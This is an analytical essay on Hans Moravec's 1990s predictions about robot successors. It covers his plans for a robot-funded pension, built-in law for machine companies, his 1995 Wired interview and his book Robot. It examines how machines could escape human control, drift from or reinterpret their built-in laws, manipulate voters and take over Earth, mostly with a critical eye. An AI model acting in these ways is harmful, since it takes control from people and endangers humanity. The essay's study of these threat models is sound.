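Moravec ends the abstracts of both essays by predicting that robots will pass through their four generations until they reason like humans. Then, "depending on your point of view", humanity will have "produced a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something quite new. He appears to have first used the phrase "worthy successor" in the 1991 abstract.

The same events can be described as other beings replacing humanity, if humanity is a biological species, or as humanity changing its body, if humanity is mainly a culture. Moravec repeated his argument about two heredities in the 1991 essay to make the second view seem natural. The choice matters less to an individual, because a person who stays biological in 2050 has not transformed into anything under either description.

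Moravec never explained what would make a successor worthy. His abstracts describe machines that move, learn, model the world and reason. In 1993 he added that they would carry on until "coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought". In today's debate, a worthy successor is a machine mind good enough that humans could rightly hand the future to it. Dan Faggella, in his current campaign, treats the phrase as a standard that machines could fail to meet, whereas Moravec used it for an outcome he expected anyway.

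### The preserve

In 1991 Moravec wrote that fourth-generation robots could replace people in every essential task, and society could then run "increasingly well without us". Production would move into the solar system, where machines work well and resources are greater, "leaving behind a nature preserve subsidized from space". Meek humans would inherit the Earth, and machines the rest of the universe.

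This leaves open why the machines would go on paying. The only reason Moravec gave in 1991 was that they would evolve among people, "sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values". This is the claim of value inheritance, that machines built and taught by humans would keep human goals and values. But earlier in the same essay, he predicted that robots would start as perfect slaves, then make more decisions alone as they grew more competent and slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own", while people came to depend on them completely. Such robots might still be friendly, but people who could not do without them would want a better guarantee than the robots' upbringing, and two years later Moravec tried to supply one.

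### A pension from birth

Moravec's 1993 plan starts from the expectation that robots will take over food production and manufacturing, while people increasingly work to amuse one another. He argued that this arrangement could not last by itself, because people who sell services depend on customers who earn money in the primary industries. Once robots run those industries, the money stops coming back, since robots don't buy frivolous things. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

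Shareholders would still have an income, since automation can replace a worker but not an owner. Moravec compared the result to feudal society, with capital in place of land, and doubted that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would tolerate it. James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec thought the United States could provide an income for everyone through Social Security, its public pension system. Too few workers would be left to support the retired baby boomers, so the system would need money from general taxes anyway. Taxes on robot companies could fill the gap, and governments could then gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model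 human race".

Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, asked about the pension shortly before the planned publication of *The Age of Mind*. Moravec answered that redistribution was the only solution he could see, "despite my free-market reflexes", because incentives to work harder are pointless when people at their best are no match for the machines. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, was less convinced. He argued on a mailing list for Extropians that people who held assets besides their own labour need not fall far behind. Moravec replied in the Extropians Digest (1993) that many people are not equipped to invest and that even clever investors have bad luck. Someone whose investments have gone to zero and whose labour is almost worthless has no way to recover. This is a good answer, and it also explains why he wanted a public pension instead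 of leaving people to save for themselves.

Moravec was optimistic about idleness. Hunter-gatherers in a kind climate could find several days' food in an afternoon, he wrote, so people are well adapted to being "idle rich". His modern example was the Gulf states, where most citizens seemed happy to live on oil money while foreigners did the work.

The pension is more fragile than Moravec made it sound. He expected large countries to matter less and people to scatter into small communities, which he called tribes, each taxing the companies on its territory. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away and so "learn modesty of expectation". He also expected poorer countries to attract robot industries by charging them less. But a company without workers can settle almost anywhere, so if every tribe undercuts its neighbours' taxes, the pension could fall a long way. Moravec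 seems to have seen this, because he told Blair that the scheme needed "a little bit of human collusion", with international regulations to protect the weaker countries.

### Votes for humans only

A tax on robot companies lasts only as long as people control the law, so Moravec reserved the vote for humans. He saw neither precedent nor motive for extending it to robots, and called the vote one of the very few advantages humans would retain. The robots would act through companies, which the law already treats roughly as he wanted. A corporation may own property and sign contracts, but it has no right to life. Courts can fine, restrict or dissolve it, and could do so even if no human worked there.

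Moravec expected some ethical debate but thought there should be "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that enslaving a human takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance because slavery frustrates the slave's inherited needs, whereas engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role. He added that nature has done something similar with worker ants and with mothers who sacrifice themselves for their young.

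Designing robots to enjoy serving deals with the suffering in slavery, but perhaps not with everything that is wrong with it. If somebody bred human beings to love serving, most people would object to the breeding, however happy the servants were. Moravec could reply that a robot has no earlier wishes for its maker to override, so it has lost nothing. The reply has some force, but it fits poorly with his description of robots as "mind children", because parents do not usually design their heirs to enjoy servitude. In this plan the robots on Earth are not really heirs, and any machines that deserve to be called successors live in space.

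### Law as a motive

Voters could control robot companies by punishing any that broke the law, if necessary with force bought from other companies. They could also set a company's goals through its software.

The second method divides the machine's mind into two kinds of module. Powerful modules for reasoning and simulation make plans and predict their results. Much simpler modules, like the kitchen robot's "pain" and "pleasure" routines, score those results as good or bad. The planner can be far cleverer than any human, but it pursues only what the simpler modules score as good, so whoever writes them sets the character of the whole company. Moravec wanted the law to require an elaborate version of the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbid robots to harm people and, subject to that, make them obey people and preserve themselves. Moravec's version might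 contain the entire body of corporate law, including provisions on human rights and monopolies, with weights to settle conflicts between them.

Suppose such a company could save money by dumping poison near a village. Its planner predicts both the saving and the harm, and its scoring modules penalize the harm so heavily that the plan scores worse than paying for proper disposal. The company therefore does not want to dump the poison, and it needs no fear of punishment to stop it. Moravec thought such companies would be extraordinarily trustworthy, even "happy to die to ensure their legality".

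The planner makes the robot clever, but its good behaviour comes from the scoring, which people write and the law requires. Its affection likewise comes from the job it was made for. Moravec told Blair that a sense of love would be natural in a robot designed to serve a human, because it would estimate what makes its owner happy and adjust its behaviour to make them happier. When the design goes wrong, through accident, unexpected interactions or human malice, the result could be a rogue company with "superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals". Moravec evidently did not expect the intelligence to correct the goals. Philosophers later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and his rogue company is a fair example.

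Moravec admitted that companies would sometimes find "creative interpretations of the laws" built into them, and he allowed for a period of tuning to secure the intended spirit. But tuning requires people to notice when a mind much cleverer than theirs has misread the law, and the company may sincerely believe that its reading is correct. Whether it accepts correction depends on whether its scoring modules favor being corrected. A company that respects the law might accept it, since the law provides for its own amendment, but Moravec did not discuss this.

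The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already raised a different worry at a symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) granted that a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities was a wonderful dream. But he argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines.

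Moravec's partial answer was what he called "police" clauses, which would lead lawful companies to act together against an outlaw by refusing it services or, if that failed, by using force. An unrestricted company may be better at its work, but it would gain little from this if nobody sold it energy or parts. The clauses would work only while the lawful companies together were stronger than the outlaw, so he added rules against monopoly. A company that grew too large would have to split into competing ones, and the law would limit collusion among them. The companies would therefore have to combine against outlaws but for no other purpose, and humans would have to tell police actions from cartels.

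Moravec's plan for Earth looks weakest in its account of how companies would serve their customers. Basic goods would be too cheap to yield much profit, so companies would compete to please increasingly jaded customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology. The superintelligences, "just doing their job", would manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He seems not to have minded this. But the same people would also vote on taxes, which he expected to be a company's biggest expense, so every company would have a reason to nudge them toward lower ones. Built-in law could forbid this, but Moravec proposed no such rule, and the line between advertising and politics is hard to police even when humans write the advertisements.

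### The price of an upgrade

Humans lack the built-in laws that restrain robot companies, so a person who replaced body and brain with machinery, as in the operation in *Mind Children*, could become as powerful as a company without its restraints. Moravec did not want to ban such conversions, because some people would convert in secret, with "potential for very ugly confrontations" when others found out. He also did not want to leave them unregulated, because transformed humans with great power and little accountability might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident.

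Moravec's compromise allowed people on Earth to perfect their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to renounce legal standing as a human being, losing the protection of the corporate police, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get absolute freedom and a severance payment large enough for a comfortable homestead in space. He wrote that "the garden of earthly delights will be reserved for the meek" and that those who wanted to eat from the tree of knowledge would have to go.

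People who fear being left behind can still upload themselves and join the machines, as in *Mind Children*, but they give up their home and every legal protection. Moravec suggested that voters might let people hedge by leaving a copy behind, "psychologically modified to prefer staying", while a bolder copy emigrated. If a person is a pattern, both copies have some claim to be that person. But the copy that stays is content because somebody edited it to be, just as the robots are made to enjoy their bondage.

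The exile rule suggests that Moravec had limited trust in value inheritance in practice. Nobody could have a better claim to human values than a former human, with human memories and a human childhood, yet Moravec would not let one grow without limit on Earth.

### Exes

Companies would move into space because taxes on large, dangerous plants on Earth would be high and competition for customers would demand enormous research projects. Sunlight and vacuum in space suit machines, though they kill living things, and a small "seed" landed on an asteroid could use local material to grow into a facility of almost any size. A space division stays concerned with Earth as long as its parent company sells to people there. When the parent fails, its distant divisions carry on without it. Moravec coined the word "Exes" for these orphaned companies and for the former humans who had taken the exit.

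Ex-humans start out free of built-in law, while in ex-companies its influence fades over time. The law mostly concerns people, taxes and earthly markets, so it rarely applies to a company far from all of them. The Exes also continually redesign themselves, with no voters to direct the changes, and the old laws "diminish in significance".

One could object that a machine happy to die to stay legal would preserve that attitude through every redesign, just as a mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her stop loving them, even if it gave her more free time. Moravec did not consider this objection. He described drift more than rebellion. No Ex has to decide to abandon the law, but each redesign makes the law's unused parts matter a little less. If he was right, built-in law would not be enough on Earth either without voters to maintain it.

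Selection also works differently in space. On Earth, only companies that please human customers earn enough to survive, while in space an Ex has to keep up with other Exes. Moravec compared the scene to pond water under a microscope, with entities as large as planets in place of the bacteria. Foresight would let them settle most conflicts by surrender, compromise, joint venture or merger. But an entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", and its matter, energy and useful thoughts will then serve another's goals. Moravec thought this might be routine for humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" before leaving. A few might escape beyond the solar system. Others, like "Faust soliciting bids for his soul", might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance.

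Being eaten does not have to mean oblivion, since the useful thoughts survive, but the eater decides which ones are useful. The escapees would not be safe for good either. In the excerpt from *The Age of Mind* printed with Blair's interview, a bubble of matter converted into computers expands as fast as any warning of it could travel. It absorbs even the early Exes in their outbound starships, who may go on living as simulations inside it without noticing.

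### Why Exes might be decent

Moravec still thought that most Exes would behave well toward one another, and he gave two reasons. The more persuasive is reputation, which he called "a ponderous force" in "the land of immortals." He wrote that a human being can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, but a superintelligence could remember its dealings with billions, as a credit bureau does. Immortal traders with such memories would avoid cheats, so honest traders would find partners more easily.

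Moravec did not put this into symbols, but it matches a standard result about repeated dealings. Suppose that an Ex gains *b* from each deal with a partner, could gain *g* by robbing that partner now, and values the next deal at a fraction δ of the present one. If robbery ends all later deals, honesty pays as long as

$$\frac{\delta\, b}{1-\delta} \ge g$$

With δ at 0.5, honesty pays only if the robbery is worth no more than one deal. With δ at 0.99, it pays unless the robbery is worth more than 99 deals. Long life raises δ, and long memories increase a cheat's losses, because other partners leave too. Moravec's argument is therefore a good one when applied to traders.

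If a human has nothing to sell, the gain *b* from future deals is zero. The left-hand side is then zero even with immortality and a perfect memory, so an Ex with any use for the human's land or matter does better by taking it.

Moravec doubted that humans would have much to sell. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagined a future in which minds inside a vast computer network trade their work for memory and computing time. Those that produce too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others. He estimated that a human mind takes less than 10<sup>15</sup> bits to store but that its simulated body and surroundings could take a thousand times as much. An artificial mind of equal intelligence would need no simulated body, so an uploaded human would be like somebody in a deep-sea diving suit "plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins". A few might live by making human-flavoured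 art. The rest would have a strong incentive to strip away the simulated body and then buy better mental parts from the machines, until what remained could "in no sense be considered any longer human".

An Ex that ate defenceless neighbours might not frighten its trading partners, because they can tell a broken contract from the seizure of somebody who never had one. So an Ex's concern for its reputation might not protect the helpless, even indirectly. A whaling company, for example, could pay its debts promptly for a century while killing whales.

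A better argument is that each Ex might want a general rule that the strong spare the weak, because none can be sure of staying on top. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed something similar, which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge found the idea wonderful but noted that its payoff was hard to state in game theory and that most of his friends did not believe in it. The weak have nothing to give in return for mercy, so the strong would have to keep the rule to their own disadvantage. Moravec apparently did not count on such a rule, since he expected the slow to be eaten as a matter of course.

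Moravec's other reason for expecting decency was that Exes would be cautious about changing themselves. He argued that even a superintelligence cannot foresee the results of changing its own basic character, so it will rely on long-tested principles. He expected Exes to divide their minds into a detailed design, which they change often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which they seldom change and deliberately do not question. Ex-humans would probably stay humanly decent ("Why choose to become a psychopath?"), and ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law.

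Moravec says an ex-company retains much of corporate law, which is hard to reconcile with his remark, a few paragraphs earlier, that the built-in laws lose their significance in space. Perhaps Exes would keep some laws and drop others. They would have good reason to keep rules about property and contract, which are useful in their dealings with each other. Rules about taxes and human rights have no use where there are no humans, but those are the ones people on Earth would care about. Human decency is not a very reassuring standard either, since many decent people eat animals.

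Constitutions also change, if slowly. Exes sometimes alter theirs or adopt parts of another's. The versions that help an Ex survive among other Exes spread and the others die out, so that constitutions become, in Moravec's phrase, "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world". A clause that protected humans would bring its owner no benefit and would put it at a disadvantage whenever humans occupied useful matter. The clause might last a long time, as useless organs do, but selection would work against it. In an essay that Hanson (2000) quoted with approval on a mailing list, Moravec said that long-run survival requires "change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors and predators keep raising the standard. Selection could therefore turn Exes into psychopaths without any of them choosing to become one.

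### How long Earth would hold

People on Earth therefore rely on the companies that the law still governs. Moravec suggested widening the police clauses into a planetary defence, but he also wrote that the frontier, being less restricted and more competitive, would develop faster than Earth's "tame economy". Vinge's worry about restricted machines therefore applies on a larger scale. The lawful companies can starve an outlaw on Earth, but most of the population in space are outlaws, and they are improving more quickly.

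Hanson pressed Moravec on this in July 1993, describing the vision as a split between "a peaceful socialist Earth" and "a dog-eat-dog scramble in space". He suspected that Moravec was torn between two futures and had put one in each place, and he thought the real future would not be divided that way. Moravec's reply, which appeared in the Extropians Digest, conceded most of the point. He wrote that in the easiest future the robots take over as soon as they can "and biology is a dead duck". His own version "holds the fort a little longer" in one unusual place through "deft social-robotic engineering". He doubted that Earth's "wimpy welfare system" could make much headway against the wild life outside, but thought it could defend the planet "temporarily".

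In May 1994, Moravec published a shorter version of the plan, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, which describes the pension, the built-in law and the Exes in almost the same words. He did not mention there that Earth's safety would be temporary.

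## The 1995 Wired interview: a painless takeover and resurrection by simulation

In 1993 Moravec conceded that his lawful robot companies could protect the Earth only for a while. Two years later the science fiction writer Charles Platt asked him what would happen after that, and Moravec gave some of his frankest answers about human extinction. Platt published them in October 1995 in *Superhumanism*, his profile of Moravec for *Wired*. Platt was a friendly interviewer and had credited Moravec in his novel *The Silicon Man*, but he also quoted the critics Weizenbaum and Penrose, and a book reviewer, Poovan Murugesan, who accused Moravec of "irresponsible optimism".

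### Who said what

The interview is easy to misquote because Platt's paraphrases lead directly into Moravec's answers and the magazine added a subtitle. Elon University's database of old predictions reprints long passages, which make it possible to tell who said what.

| Words | Whose they are |
|---|---|
| "the Robots Will Love Us" | *Wired*'s subtitle |
| A household robot will correct its owner "because it loves you" | Moravec |
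| Machines will "render us extinct in our present form" | Platt |
| This is "the best thing we could hope for" | Platt |
| "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions" | Moravec |
| "the takeover will be swift and painless" | Moravec |
| "we literally won't know what hit us" | Platt |
| "We will be remembered as their ancestors" | Platt |
| Robots "should retain many of our priorities and values" | Platt |
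| "But I don't consider it a demise" | Moravec |

When Moravec himself mentions love, he is talking about a fourth-generation household robot whose manufacturer has programmed it to care about the owner who paid for it. The machines that later take over are different, and in these passages he never says that they love anyone.

The claim about retained values probably did come from Moravec, since he had written much the same in 1991. But in the replies Platt quotes, Moravec defends the takeover on other grounds, saying that it will not hurt, that the robots will continue the human line, and that they can bring people back.

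### How the machines get loose

Platt asked whether robots would look for loopholes in their instructions, as businesses do with regulations. Moravec answered with the police and antitrust clauses from his 1993 plan. Platt objected that these were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people set it up, and he called writing the laws "the most important thing humanity ever does", work that would draw the best minds of the 21st century.

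In his essays, Moravec had described companies that would rather die than break the law. In the interview, he admitted that this depended on people doing a very hard job well. Even then, Platt reported, the comfort would last only "for a while", because trouble would start in space.

The trouble would start as Moravec had described in 1993, when a parent company fails and its division keeps working among the asteroids. In the Elon University extracts, he calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

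A bankruptcy is enough to let such machines loose, and companies often go bankrupt. The law could perhaps prevent this by requiring every space division to shut down or accept a new owner when its parent fails, and a machine that enjoys obeying the law would comply. Moravec did not discuss such a rule. He might have said that a single lapse would defeat it, because a division that escapes can multiply.

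The escaped machines would use up the local matter and sunlight and become a dense swarm of competitors. Moravec expected little open war among them, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". They would compete by thinking better, packing more computation into less matter until they were computing at the subatomic level. The result would be a sphere of "cyberspace", matter turned into one vast computer, surrounded by a shell of robots expanding toward Earth. From a distance it would look like a warmly glowing region of space. At this point in the interview, Moravec said humanity would not last long.

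This protects people no better than the Exes' concern for their reputation did, because taking the Earth from humans would use little energy and would not weaken any machine enough for a rival to eat it.

It is also unclear why the takeover would be painless. Platt says the machines will be too advanced for anyone to understand what is happening, but birds do not understand logging, and they still starve when the forest is cut down. Speed is a better reason. In the draft of *The Age of Mind*, the sphere expands as fast as any warning of it can travel, and if that happens, people will have no time to be afraid.

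Nearly everyone thinks that killing a man in his sleep takes something enormous from him, even though he feels nothing. The Greek philosopher Epicurus disagreed, arguing that death is nothing to the person who dies, because that person is no longer there to suffer it. Moravec could hardly use this argument, since he had designed an operation to escape death.

### Simulating the dead

Moravec offered the machines' memory in place of survival. In his May 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he had explained how remembering people could amount to bringing them back. He expected the superminds of the far future to be occupied with affairs that are "to human concerns as ours are to those of bacteria". But people occasionally think about bacteria, even a particular one under a microscope, and a supermind might likewise recall some human event. With enough effort, it would reproduce the people involved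 with all the details of their bodies, thoughts and feelings. A person remembered this thoroughly would be "as alive there as anywhere".

This follows from pattern identity, and anyone who rejects that view will think that the supermind has only made a very good likeness.

Moravec thought the machines could easily afford it. He put one person with their immediate surroundings at 10<sup>18</sup> bits, so a city of a million people would take 10<sup>24</sup>. By his estimate the solar system has about 10<sup>56</sup> atoms. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, it could hold

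$$\frac{10^{56}/100}{10^{24}} = 10^{30} \text{ cities}$$

That is 10<sup>36</sup> people. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, so each could be stored about 10<sup>25</sup> times. Running the simulations would also take computation, but the margin is so large that resources do not look like the obstacle. Moravec told Platt that preserving people this way would take "very little" of the machines' resources. He added, with amusement, that they could use data compression to remove "the redundant stuff".

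Missing information is a more serious obstacle. In *Mind Children*, Moravec listed sources for a reconstruction, including a person's genetic code, film, handwriting, medical records and the memories of friends. He thought superintelligent archaeologists with instruments of atomic precision could eventually rebuild long-dead people "in near-perfect detail". A blog post in The New Atlantis calls this preposterous, using Isaac Newton as its example. It argues that the evidence about Newton has huge gaps and that scholars can interpret what exists in many ways, so the result would be closer to a caricature. For Newton's mother, there would be almost no evidence. The post's better point is that such records are mostly external. An email shows what its writer wanted somebody to read, which may not be what the writer felt.

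In Platt's more ambitious version of the method, the machines trace atomic events backward in time. The basic laws of physics allow this in principle, because the present state of a closed system fixes its past. But the Earth is not a closed system, because it sheds heat and light into space. The traces of Newton's conversations that left with them are moving away at the speed of light, so no later machine can catch up with them.

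None of this is a problem for people who are alive when the machines arrive, since their brains can still be copied. The draft printed with Blair's interview even describes the absorbed beings as "more secure in their existence" than before, because they belong to powerful patrons. On this account the takeover ends biological humanity and moves the people of that day into a simulation. But the bubble re-creates only what is "of interest" to it, and a person who survives as a valued part of somebody else depends on that patron continuing to value them.

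### The argument that we are the copies

Platt saw that if machines can re-create all of civilization, the present could be a re-creation. "Of course," said Moravec. He reasoned that the robots would re-create people any number of times, while the original world exists "at most, only once", so people are much more likely to be living in a copy. He had already made the claim in 1992, when he wrote that the present moment "almost certainly is" an event in some larger mind.

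The reasoning is a matter of counting. Suppose that the machines run *N* simulations of human history, and that nobody inside one can tell it from the original. If a person has no reason to think they are in any one of these worlds over another, their chance of being in the original is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

With 999 simulations, the chance that things are as they seem is one in a thousand. Moravec's *N* was astronomically large, so he called the chance "essentially negligible". He also thought that whether the world was simulated made no practical difference. He told Platt that people inside the scenario have to play by its rules, so they might as well pretend it is real.

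Eight years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a more careful version of the argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Platt (2007), in *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation*, complained that Moravec had proposed "exactly the same concept" in the 1990s, but did not accuse Bostrom of copying. Platt was right that the counting argument is the same, but Bostrom drew a weaker conclusion from it. He argued that at least one of three things is true: civilizations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations, those that survive almost never run many of them, or we are almost certainly living in one.

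The difference shows up in the formula. If only a fraction *f* of civilizations ever run simulations of their past, and each of those runs *N*, then the share of people who live in simulations is roughly

$$\frac{fN}{fN+1}$$

Moravec in effect took *f* to be one. If it were one in a billion and *N* were a thousand, only about one person in a million would be simulated. Harris defends something like this in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, arguing that advanced civilizations would be unlikely to run many simulations of their own history. Moravec argued in 1992 that the superminds would have so much power that the simulations would need only an "infinitesimal fraction" of it. That shows they could easily run the simulations, but not that they would want to.

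The argument also somewhat weakens Moravec's forecast of powerful machines, which he based on the history of computing. If that history is probably "a complete fabrication that never happened physically", as he wrote, then it is poor evidence about the world outside the simulation. Running the simulation would still require powerful computers somewhere, but their owners need not be humanity's descendants and may have invented human beings for the simulation.

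### Does re-creation make up for displacement?

For someone who accepts pattern identity, being copied at the moment of the takeover and living on in good conditions might be ample compensation, or even an improvement, since the copy need not age. But the machines would have to copy people accurately and then treat them well, and Moravec promised neither. He wrote in 1992 that the recall could be historically accurate or "artistically enhanced", depending on the purposes of the mind doing the recalling.

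Moravec expected history to be replayed "in many variations", and thought that most of the moments in these replays had never actually happened. Most of the simulated people would therefore not be re-creations of anyone who had lived. A woman who loses her life to the machines gains nothing if they simulate a million invented women who resemble her, however happy those women are.

An accurate replay raises the opposite problem, because it would include every famine and every torture chamber. *Resurrection through simulation*, an essay on the feasibility and ethics of the idea, replies that humans suffer a great deal, yet very few would prefer not to exist. That is true, but a man who is glad to have lived through a war may still object strongly to being made to live through it again. *You Only Live Twice*, a later paper on resurrection by simulation, suggests blunting painful experiences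 selectively. This seems kinder, though it gives up some of the accuracy that was supposed to make the simulated person the same one who died.

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) proposed that all possible worlds are equally real, and that a simulation only opens a window onto a world that exists anyway. On this view, people who create a realistic simulation of someone "writhing in pain" are not necessarily more wicked than novelists with unhappy characters, because the suffering already existed. He thought cruelty in the everyday physical world matters more because its consequences spread and cannot be undone.

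If that is right, resurrection is no compensation. A machine that runs a happy simulation of a dead man gives him nothing, since that happiness already existed. In the same essay Moravec guessed that consciousness always continues after death in some possible world, perhaps "in the minds of superintelligent successors". On that view people would survive with or without the machines' help, so displacement would do them little harm, but the same would be true of a nuclear war. Few people who worry about extinction will find this view reassuring, and it is much harder to believe than anything in his case for robots.

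If Moravec was right that the present is almost certainly a simulation run by humanity's successors, then the plague, bereavement and childhood cancer in it are evidence of how kindly those successors treat people. They may be following the historical record, but by Moravec's account nothing obliged them to.

### A new generation of children

Platt objected that the machines would eventually break free and "bring about our demise". "But I don't consider it a demise," Moravec replied. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the one before it. He added that in the long run the robots were "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are".

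Moravec's comparison of robots to children has some merit. Every generation of adults disappears, and nobody calls it a catastrophe for the species. The young take over the world without asking permission and discard much of what their parents cared about. Parents mostly accept this, and many are proud of children who surpass them. Adoption also supports Moravec's case, because it shows that heirs don't need to share their parents' genes.

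But parents die whether or not they have children, whereas in the story Moravec told Platt, humanity fails to last because the machines arrive. Children also go on to have children of their own, while a species goes extinct when there is no next generation. Moravec can count the robots as the next generation only if they belong to "us", which is what Platt was doubting.

Human generations also live together for decades. Parents bring up their children and later depend on them, and most of them come to love each other. Household robots would overlap with people in a somewhat similar way, but the machines that take over would descend from a research division on an asteroid, through a long series of redesigns, and might never have met a human being.

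Shared biology matters, even to someone with no loyalty to DNA, because children need air, water and food. However selfish they turn out to be, they will want a planet where humans can breathe, and old people will benefit from this even if nobody cares about them. Robots don't need these things, which is why they do so well in space, and they would lose nothing by taking the atmosphere apart for raw materials.

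Moravec's remark about resurrection partly concedes Platt's point, even though he means to deny it, because people need resurrecting only if they have died. The remark may well be true, since children cannot resurrect anybody, but it does not save the comparison.

### Choosing a robot

Parents usually choose to have children, even though the children never ask permission to replace them. Moravec gave Platt two answers about whether people would likewise choose the robots. He said that progress is "inflicted on people" just as natural evolution is, because progress is itself evolution, "the selection and growth of information". But he also said, "All I'm suggesting is that we give people a choice."

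The choice Moravec meant was whether to buy a housecleaning robot in the next decade, and he thought people would want one. They could then upgrade to a robot that learns, and after that to one that claims to be conscious and has only its owner's interests at heart, "because that's how it's programmed". The last upgrade would add intelligence. He expected people to like these machines and get used to them quickly.

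Both answers can be true, since a series of free choices can add up to something that nobody chose. Suppose a robot is worth $1,000 to each of ten million households, and each purchase speeds up displacement slightly, costing every household a tenth of a cent. Everybody buys, because a buyer gains $1,000 and bears only a tenth of a cent of the harm from that purchase. Together, the ten million purchases cost each household $10,000. In this invented example, no household has made a mistake, since one that refused to buy would still lose the $10,000.

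The buyers were never asked whether to let machines take over, and paying for clean floors does not mean agreeing to unsupervised research on asteroids. By the fourth generation, the robot also explains to its owners why they should not do something they want to do. If they ask it about a machine takeover, the advice comes from an interested party, or at least from a product of companies with an interest in the answer.

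Moravec argued against refusing altogether on the grounds that people already live in a world that does not suit them. They have Stone Age brains, he told Platt, adapted to villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, and they survive among millions of strangers by learning unnatural tasks, like animals trained to do circus tricks. If they tried to reverse technology, "most of us would starve". He preferred to speed up human evolution and to build "new children who are properly suited for the new conditions".

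Moravec was surely right that billions of people could not go back to hunting and gathering. But a society can keep its tractors and hospitals and still decline to build machines that redesign themselves in space. His comparison with evolution obscures this option, because evolution involves no lawmaking. He had told Platt in the same interview that writing the robots' laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. If people can write those laws, they can also decide which machines to build, and what happens to people is then partly the result of their own choices or their neighbours'.

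## Robot (1999): how humans could be priced out, and Bill Joy's reply

Oxford University Press published Moravec's second book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, in late 1998 with a 1999 date. It grew out of *The Age of Mind*, the draft he had shown Blair, and repeats a good deal from his essays. The main addition is an economic argument that people could lose the means to live even if no machine wished them harm. Moravec also advises humanity in the book to "bow out", a phrase later writers have often quoted.

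### What the book adds

Moravec's own synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, presents *Robot* as an update and expansion of *Mind Children*. Moravec had better evidence than in 1988. A machine had beaten the world chess champion, others had driven vans across thousands of miles of public road, and a program had found a proof that mathematicians had wanted for half a century. He credited much of this to computers about a hundred times as powerful as before. On one of the drives, in the summer of 1995, a Carnegie Mellon program called RALPH steered a vehicle from Washington to San Diego. *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review for applied mathematicians, reports that RALPH was in control more than 98% of the time.

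Moravec also had a new check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Case explains that makers of personal computers had settled on about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, since customers found that machines with much more memory felt slow. Moravec thought that nervous systems keep to roughly the same ratio. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, holds about one byte, the brain stores 100 million megabytes and should run at about 100 million MIPS, the figure he had already reached from the retina. But this check applies to brains a rule that reflects what computer buyers would tolerate.

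The opening chapter of *Robot* gives a new reason to welcome automation. Moravec had told Platt in 1995 that people with Stone Age brains ought to speed up their evolution. In *Robot* he suggests that they could stop trying to keep up. Each new way of life has taken longer to teach, schooling can now take up half a working lifetime, and some people never adjust. If machines do the work, humans "could return to an approximation of their ancient patterns". According to Case, Moravec puts the work in those patterns at two to four hours a day. Such a life sounds attractive, but the people living it would no longer support themselves by working.

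Humans who have been priced out would then need someone to support them. The synopsis divides superintelligent machines into "tame" ones, which people create and induce to protect and support human beings, and "wild" ones, which have escaped human constraints. The wild ones resemble the Exes in Moravec's 1993 essay, and he says that the future belongs to them. In his last two chapters they colonize space, turn into "increasingly pure thinking stuff" and spread a "Mind Fire" across the universe. The fifth chapter covers arrangements for people on Earth. Moravec's *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT* lists it as "The Age of Robots", which is also the title of the 1993 essay.

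### Marsupials in a free market

Moravec's economic argument starts from natural history. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000 (Joy 2000). The passage, as Joy gives it, begins with the general rule that species almost never survive a meeting with superior competitors. South America was once cut off from the north and full of marsupials, mammals that mostly carry their young in pouches, including equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproduction came down from the north, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the marsupials. Moravec wrote that in a "completely free marketplace", superior robots would surely do the same to humans.

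His natural history is rough. According to The Conversation's *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin*, the isthmus emerged about three million years ago, and the southern natives included sloths, anteaters, armadillos and hoofed animals as well as marsupials. Opossums, armadillos, sloths and monkeys still live in South America. His main point is better supported. According to *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals when Americas collided evident today* (2020), researchers studied fossils from both continents to explain why so many northern mammals live in the south and so few southern ones in the north, and they traced the imbalance to heavier extinction among the southern animals.

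The natives lost badly, though some kept a way of life that the newcomers never took over. Humans would need a similar niche, and the market competition described in *Robot* might leave them none. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People who could not afford the necessities of life "would be squeezed out of existence".

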